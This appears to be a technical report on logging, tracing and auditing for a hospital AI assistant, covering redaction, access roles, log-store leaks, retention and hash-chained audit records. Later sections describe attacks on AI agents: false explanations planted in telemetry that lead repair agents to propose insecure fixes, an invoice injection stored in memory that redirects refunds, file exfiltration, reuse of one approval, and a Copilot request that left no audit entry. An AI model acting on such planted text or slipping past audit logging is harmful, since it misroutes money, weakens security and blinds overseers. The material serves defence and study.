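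pseudonym = HMAC(K, patient number)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a secret key K and a piece of text. A hash without a key would give little protection, because there are only 10 million seven-digit patient numbers and anybody could hash them all on an ordinary computer and look up the pseudonym. With HMAC, the attacker would also need K. The pseudonyms still link a patient's visits, and a long list of visit dates can identify someone. Changing the key each month would limit this, but engineers could not follow a patient's case from one month to the next.

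Where redaction happens also matters. OpenTelemetry allows a hook, a function inside the assistant's own process that can change messages before the software records them. A separate program can also redact telemetry on its way to the store, but by then the raw text has left the assistant's process, and a mistake in that program's settings could send it on unredacted.

### Content stored under the source's permissions

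The hospital can also store the text separately and put only a pointer to it in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of telemetry. Shah and Kathrotia propose a similar division, with identifiers and hashes in the record and the full text in an access-controlled or encrypted store. Dr Osei's question would then go through these steps:

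1. The record tool returns the patient record. The software saves the text in a content store, along with the record's identifier and its permissions.
2. The trace receives a pointer to that text, its length and a keyed hash of it. Later model calls that include the same record receive the same pointer.
3. An engineer opens the trace and sees the order of the calls, their timing and the pointers.
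4. If the engineer follows the pointer, the content store checks whether this person may currently read the patient record, and refuses.

The text now has the same readers as the original, and one stored copy replaces six. To keep traces useful, the software should save each part of the context separately, so that the engineer can still read the assistant's instructions and a public price list even when other parts of the same prompt are restricted. The model's answer needs the same restrictions as a summary of everything in the context.

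This arrangement makes debugging slower and gives the hospital a second store to run. If an upload fails, the text may be missing when an engineer needs it. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet settled on a common way to record the pointers, so the hospital's trace viewer may not be able to follow them. Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 agent runs with deliberately introduced faults, but they measured how well the records located the faults, not how well the separation keeps text confidential.

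Under the conventions, the hook that uploads content should work independently of the settings for capturing messages and run whether or not the system keeps the trace. If the hospital keeps only 1% of its traces to save space, the hook will still upload the text of every request, and switching off message capture won't stop it. The conventions describe the hook for instructions and messages, so the hospital also has to check what happens to the separate fields for tool arguments and results.

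### Roles for people who read logs

Most people who use logs don't need to read patients' text. The hospital could give them separate roles and test new features with invented patients, whose records any developer may read in full.

| Role | Traces without content | Full traces of invented patients | Text from real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | yes | no | no |
| Developer | yes | yes | one trace at a time, with approval |
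| Auditor | yes | no | only for cases under review |

Operators can usually keep the system running with only timing and error types. A developer sometimes needs the real text because a fault occurs only with a certain letter. Somebody responsible for patient data can then give the developer access to that one trace for a few hours. This delays the repair, but it avoids giving every developer permanent access to all patients' text. Auditors check who did what, which rarely requires reading the record.

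The roles have to apply to every route to the logs. If developers can query the database behind the trace viewer directly, they can bypass the viewer's restrictions. The viewer also has to check that each logged-in user is allowed to read the logs they request. In January 2026, researchers found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console run by the toy maker Bondu and read more than 50,000 chats between children and its AI toys, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. The console authenticated users but apparently had no useful check on what they were allowed to read. Bondu closed it quickly and said it had found no misuse beyond the researchers' access.

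### Log stores left open

A log store may also have no access control. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz took only minutes to find a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. One table, called `log_stream`, had more than a million entries, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. The database also allowed full control over its contents. Wiz thought an attacker might have been able to read passwords and files from the server, but didn't try it. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) covered the disclosure.

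A larger exposure followed in 2026 at 302.ai, a company that resells access to many providers' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a public storage area with 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs. Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a manufacturer ran through 302.ai, so 302.ai exposed the chats of the manufacturer's customers, who had probably never heard of it. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the data. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the researchers found the files in early August and the company closed access a month later.

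Attackers can also target monitoring companies. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into a cloud account of Braintrust, which evaluates and monitors AI systems. In May 2026 the company urged customers to replace the AI provider keys they had stored with it. A hospital that uses such a service should give it a separate key with few permissions, so the hospital can cancel that key without stopping the assistant.

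Once text is in another company's systems, the hospital depends on that company to delete it. Loma Linda University Health in California asked an outside AI platform to delete a file with patient information that had been uploaded by mistake during a research study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Loma Linda University Health reports AI platform data exposure*. The incident did not involve logging, but a hospital that routinely sends full traces to a vendor also depends on that vendor to delete them.

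### Encryption and short retention

If 302.ai had encrypted the chats before storing them, they would have been much less useful to a stranger. Disk encryption alone would not have helped, because a public storage area decrypts its files for everyone. The supplier that serves 40 hospitals could encrypt each hospital's logged text with a different key and keep the keys elsewhere. An open storage area would then expose only unreadable files, and a stolen key would decrypt only one hospital's text.

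Separate keys make it harder to look for a fault across all the hospitals, since the supplier's software has to decrypt each hospital's logs to search them. They also don't restrict engineers whose tools have the keys. But the supplier can delete a departing hospital's key, which makes its logged text unreadable even in old backups.

Short retention limits how much text a leak can expose. Suppose the hospital records q requests a day, keeps the text for T days and leaves the store open for D days before noticing. Someone who reads it throughout can get the text of:

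q(T + D) requests

If a log store receives 2,000 requests a day and is left open for 30 days, it exposes 240,000 requests with 90-day retention and 74,000 with seven-day retention. Cutting retention by 92% reduces the exposure by only 69% because new requests keep arriving while the store is open. DeepSeek's exposed logs dated back only to 6 January, about three weeks before the disclosure, but contained over a million entries.

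With seven-day retention, engineers can't read the text behind a fault reported after two weeks. The hospital could keep traces without content for longer, since many faults show up in the timing or sequence of calls, and save a trace's full text when a user reports a problem. The hospital also has to keep some records for legal reasons, so it needs to separate them from text kept only for debugging.

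### Agents that search logs

Software agents now read logs too. Suppose the hospital adds a `search_logs` tool so that staff can ask the assistant why a request failed. The tool uses an account that can read the whole trace store. If a clerk asks why a question about a scan failed, the tool acts as a confused deputy and returns Dr Osei's trace, which contains the patient's record. The filter that limits the clerk to 500 passages doesn't prevent this, because it covers the corpus and not the trace store.

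The tool should therefore search with the clerk's permissions and return only the clerk's own traces, without content. If it follows a pointer to stored text, the content store should check the clerk's access as it would an engineer's.

An agent that reads logs for an engineer also needs limits. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that logs routinely contain credentials, internal network addresses and user data, so sending them unchanged to another company's model risks a leak. The agent also leaves its own traces, which may contain the text it has read. If logs and traces are both kept for seven days, a record the agent reads on the sixth day will remain in its trace until the thirteenth, unless the software carries over the original expiry date.

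### False explanations in telemetry

Outsiders can write some of what these agents read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that people who send requests to a system choose many of the strings in its logs, such as file names, search parameters and browser user-agent strings. Good logging software records these strings faithfully, so they reach a model that reads the log just as instructions hidden in a retrieved document would.

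Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use this to mislead agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. They sent faulty requests to a public website so that its telemetry would include text they had chosen. The text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggested a repair that would weaken security, such as returning to an old software version with a known flaw. The attack required no privileged account or prior knowledge of the system.

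The researchers ran 180 trials with three test applications, two agent designs and two models. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, so newer models may resist better, but the more careful agent design with GPT-4.1 still proposed the attacker's repair in 82% of its trials. Another model judged whether the proposed repairs matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes.

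Ordinary injected commands, by contrast, never worked in a smaller comparison with one application and GPT-4o. The agent identified about half of them as malicious and mostly ignored the rest. The false explanations also consistently got past three existing prompt-injection detectors. A person approving the repair may also miss the attack, because it is designed to produce a normal-looking repair.

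### Removing outsiders' text before an agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It works in two stages:

1. Before the agent goes into use, the software sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find. It then searches the telemetry for the marker and builds templates that show which parts of each message an outsider can control.
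2. While the agent is working, the software replaces those parts with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused several errors. The raw logs stay unchanged for human readers.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence on, none succeeded, and they report that the agents did their normal work as well as before. But the defence depends on finding every entry point. A model writes many of the templates, and the researchers recommend that people check them. Someone also has to repeat the first stage when a new version of the website logs different data.

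The method suits server logs because an engineer can usually diagnose a broken server without reading what visitors typed. It works less well for the hospital assistant's own traces, because an agent investigating why the assistant gave a wrong answer has to read the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and an attacker may have written any of the passages.

The hospital can limit what an agent that investigates wrong answers does with its conclusions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes an agent that can choose only from a fixed list of actions. Ordinary software turns each choice into a prepared command and checks every argument before running it. The hospital's agent could have an even shorter list, such as opening a trace and filing a report for a developer. A false explanation could still waste the developer's time, but the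 agent could not change the assistant's software or permissions.

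## Keeping an audit record that shows who authorised each action

For each action, the audit record should identify the person whose authority the assistant used, the agent that acted, the permission the agent had been given, the policy version that allowed the action, the data the action was based on and the action's effect. If a hospital deletes the text of requests after seven days and a patient disputes a refund three months after the assistant issued it, the investigator has to rely on this separate record.

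### Why matching ordinary logs fails

Suppose the assistant reaches the billing system through one service account, and two clerks use it at the same time. The billing log shows that "hospital-assistant" refunded $120 on invoice 4471 and $90 on invoice 4480. The sign-in log shows that both clerks were at work. Either clerk could have requested either refund, so the logs are consistent with four combinations of clerk and refund. With ten refunds, there would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations.

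A token exchange solves this part of the problem by putting the clerk's name on each refund. But one clerk may have several tasks under way, and the name alone doesn't show which of them led to a refund. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call each such grant of authority from a user to an agent a delegation. They prove that ordinary logs can't in general show which delegation an action belonged to. Let E be the recorded events, C the links of cause and effect between them, A their attributes (such as user, action and time) and R the assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary logging amounts to a function that drops R:

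F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A)

Two different assignments therefore produce identical logs, so no later analysis can distinguish the assignments. The proof is simple because it assumes that the logs lack the relevant field. In practice, the hospital has to record the delegation when the action occurs.

A trace identifier doesn't reliably show which delegation authorised an action. A refund that waits an hour for a supervisor's approval may resume in a new trace, and a retry may start another. One trace can also cover two delegations if the assistant passes part of the work to a second agent with narrower permissions.

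In Mishra and Sharad's simulation of 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, delegations with parallel subtasks broke into a median of 35 unconnected pieces, and those with many retries into 55. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events, respectively. Grouping by trace worked well in a third workflow, with several cooperating agents, because each delegation produced one connected trace. Combining traces with users, tools and times typically recovered every event in all three workflows, but this measure doesn't count other people's actions included by mistake.

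### A record for the clerk's refund

Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway between agents and tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every call. The hospital's enforcement point is already in the right place to do this. For the clerk's refund, it could write the following entry:

| Field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `time`, `event_id` | 12 November 2026, 10:00:07; e3 | When it happened |
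| `delegation_id` | del_58c1 | The clerk's request |
| `delegation_parent_id` | none | Any larger delegation behind it |
| `user_id`, `role` | clerk_17, billing clerk | Whose authority the assistant used |
| `agent_id` | hospital-assistant | Which agent acted |
| `permission` | `refunds:write`, token no. 8812 | What the clerk had delegated |
| `policy` | version 12, rule `small_refund` | Why the call was allowed |
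| `approval` | none required | Any supervisor's decision |
| `operation`, `resource` | refund $120, invoice 4471 | The exact call |
| `inputs` | e2, with a keyed hash of the invoice | The data behind the call |
| `outcome` | success, payment no. 90217 | The effect |
| `trace_id` | T3 | Where engineers can find the timing |

The entry contains the token's number rather than the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token. Mishra and Sharad's format has no dedicated field for the policy version, but the hospital needs one. If the billing department lowers the limit for small refunds in December, an investigator who checks a November refund against the new rule will wrongly conclude that the assistant broke it. The hospital also has to keep old versions of the policy.

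The delegation identifier connects this entry to the other steps of the request:

| Entry | Action | `delegation_id` | `trace_id` |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Search for the rules on double charges | del_58c1 | T1 |
| e2 | Read invoice 4471 | del_58c1 | T2 |
| e3 | Refund $120 on invoice 4471 | del_58c1 | T3 |
| e4 | Email the patient | del_58c1 | T4 |

One search for `del_58c1` finds all four entries, although they belong to four traces. An auditor can then use the payment number to look up the payment in the billing system's own accounts. If the assistant hands the email to another agent, that agent gets a new identifier with `del_58c1` as its parent, and a search can include all identifiers descended from `del_58c1`.

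The gateway has to take the delegation identifier, like the user's identity, from the signed-in session and not from anything the agent writes. When the gateway can't identify the delegation, it should record "unknown", so that investigators can tell a missing identifier from one that wasn't needed.

For held refunds, the record should also count how often the assistant has used each approval, and the enforcement point should check that count before it releases a refund. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which an agent that retried or resumed after a crash used a single approval several times, each time with a fresh single-use token.

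Mishra and Sharad's extra fields increased the average entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls in a small test. Typical investigations took 1 to 3 query steps instead of 6 to 14. At 2,000 requests a day with four entries each, the hospital would store about 4.7 megabytes a day, or less than a gigabyte in six months. By design, the gateway assigns every event it handles to the right delegation, but it has no record of calls that bypass it.

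### Tracing an action back to its cause

A delegation shows whose authority the agent used, but not whether that person wanted the result. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send refunds to a certain account. The agent saves this to its memory as a fact about the supplier, and a week later, when another clerk asks it to issue a refund, it sends the money to that account. The audit record correctly lists the second clerk's delegation, but the agent chose the account because of the instruction it saved in the earlier session.

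Shah and Kathrotia want the software around the model to record each transfer of information that could carry such a fault. They distinguish eight kinds:

- the agent reads outside data
- the software assembles the context
- it shortens a long context
- it saves something to memory
- it merges memories
- the agent acts on an outside system
- the software returns to an earlier state
- the agent delegates work to another agent

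Each entry lists the transfer's inputs and outputs, with their hashes and trust labels. An investigator can use these to trace the wrong refund back to the memory, and from there to the invoice.

The entries also show which user instructions the software lost. A clerk might say "don't email the patient until I've checked the amount", and the software could drop that instruction when it summarises a long conversation. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. Their design saves a list of constraints before untrusted text arrives, and a model later checks whether each one is still in the summary.

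Of their 240 test runs, 120 were normal and 120 had deliberate faults, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| What the software recorded | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's standard spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
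| All transfers, fixed and model checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Seven of the eight kinds of entry took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and the eighth, for shortened contexts, took 82. The model-based checks take longer because each needs another model call.

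The detection figures are probably too optimistic for real use, because Shah and Kathrotia chose six families of faults that their records were designed to reveal, and real failures will include others. Still, the comparison shows that a complete list of tool calls can leave out most of the explanation. The hospital could start with the two links that matter most for refunds, from outside text to memory and from memory to action.

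### Application records and operating-system records

All these entries come from software built specifically for agents. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a typical version, a Python package that wraps an agent's functions. It writes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails, so a start entry with no matching end entry suggests that the action was interrupted. But if the agent runs a program that starts three others, the wrapper may record only the first program.

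Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record agents from outside, using eBPF, a feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the operating system's kernel. One such program reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it unencrypted. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact. AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways:

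1. It follows each new program back to the agent that started it.
2. It looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response.
3. It matches file names, addresses and commands in the response with those in the system events.

In one demonstration, an agent building a program followed a hidden instruction to read a system file and send it to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model correctly identified the attack. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and a single attack is weak evidence of how many others the second model would miss.

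| Question | Application's record | Operating system's record |
|---|---|---|
| Which clerk and delegation? | yes | no |
| Which policy rule allowed the call? | yes | no |
| What did the model write? | yes | yes, if it can read the traffic |
| Which files did a started program open? | often not | yes |
| Did the money move? | only what the billing system replied | no |

The hospital needs the application's record for refunds and would benefit from the operating system's record where the assistant runs its own code. A microVM has its own kernel, so the monitoring there would have to run inside the sandbox. AgentSight also copies whole prompts, so its output needs the same restrictions as any other log that contains patients' text. Only the billing system's accounts are reliable for answering the last question in the table.

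### Detecting altered entries

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the record. An append-only store accepts new entries but refuses to edit or delete old ones. A hash chain adds a way to check this. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that almost certainly changes if the text does, and each entry's code also depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

The sign ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. With invented four-character codes, the chain for three of the clerk's entries might be:

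| Entry | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| Refund $120 | 7c1e | b093 |
| Email the patient | b093 | 52fa |

If somebody changes $120 to $20, the second entry's code becomes, say, e6d8. The third entry still contains the old code, b093, so the two no longer match. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

Someone with full control of the store could change an entry and recalculate every later code, or remove the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. To detect this, the hospital can send the latest code to an outside party every hour. Any change to older entries then conflicts with a code that the hospital can't alter, though entries added since the last hourly copy can still be changed undetected. Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such codes on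 a public ledger. In tests with artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

The agent's credentials must not give it access to the audit store. An agent that follows planted text could delete the evidence if it had permission to. Even with permission only to add entries, it could falsely record that a supervisor had approved a refund, and the chain would preserve that entry like any other. The enforcement point should write the entries with a credential that the agent can't reach.

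The same separation should apply to people who configure the assistant. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August and September 2025, someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its sign-in requirement, switch off its conversation log and publish the agent without leaving the audit entries that Microsoft had documented. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it by early October. Datadog later found that two of the four types of event again went unrecorded at least some of the time, but Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce this.

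### Entries that were never written

A hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without listing it in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the usual record. Korman found the fault by chance, so some companies' logs probably have gaps that nobody intended.

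According to Korman, Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and said it did not plan to notify customers. Microsoft also declined to list the fault in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because the fix needed no action from customers and the fault was not "critical". heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that, when the request was repeated with a test file after the fix, the audit record listed the file. This is good evidence that the fix works for new requests, but the fix can't restore entries missing from earlier months.

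A hospital can look for missing audit entries by comparing independent records. If the billing system shows 400 refunds by the assistant in a day and the audit store has entries for 397, three refunds bypassed the enforcement point or its logging failed. Reads are harder to compare because they change nothing, so the document store has to keep its own list of what it sent to the assistant. The hospital can also test for gaps by asking the assistant to open a test file in several ways and confirming that each request leaves an entry.

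Some omissions result from a design choice. AgentTrace never lets a logging failure stop the agent, which is sensible for debugging. For refunds, the hospital should instead refuse the call if the enforcement point can't record it first. An outage of the audit store would then stop refunds, but clerks could still look up prices.

### Legal duties to keep and delete logs

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The Act prescribes no log format and, for most systems, no particular fields (Help Net Security, *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*).

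Both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the European Commission's *Article 26* makes an exception for different requirements in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

These duties don't apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union now has two starting dates:

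- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as many medical devices

Systems in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, while an assistant that searches documents and issues refunds probably isn't.

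However, European data-protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and an audit entry with a clerk's identifier and a patient's invoice number is personal data even without any medical text. Detailed records can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side may demand that file.

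The hospital can largely meet both demands by keeping the audit entries for six months, or for as long as patients can dispute a bill, and deleting the text of requests after seven days. The assistant's memory complicates this because Shah and Kathrotia want the conversation behind a memory kept for as long as the memory exists, so that investigators can trace its origin. If the hospital must delete the conversation sooner, it should delete the memory too.

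Deletion also has to work with the hash chain, since removing an entry would look like tampering. For each entry, the software can store the personal details separately with their own random key, kₙ, and put only a keyed hash of them in the chain:

cₙ = HMAC(kₙ, detailsₙ)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ other fieldsₙ ‖ cₙ)

When the details expire, the hospital deletes them along with the key. The code cₙ stays in the chain, so investigators can still check the remaining entries, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the patient. Once a whole month of entries has expired, the hospital can delete them all and keep only the last code as the starting point for the next month.
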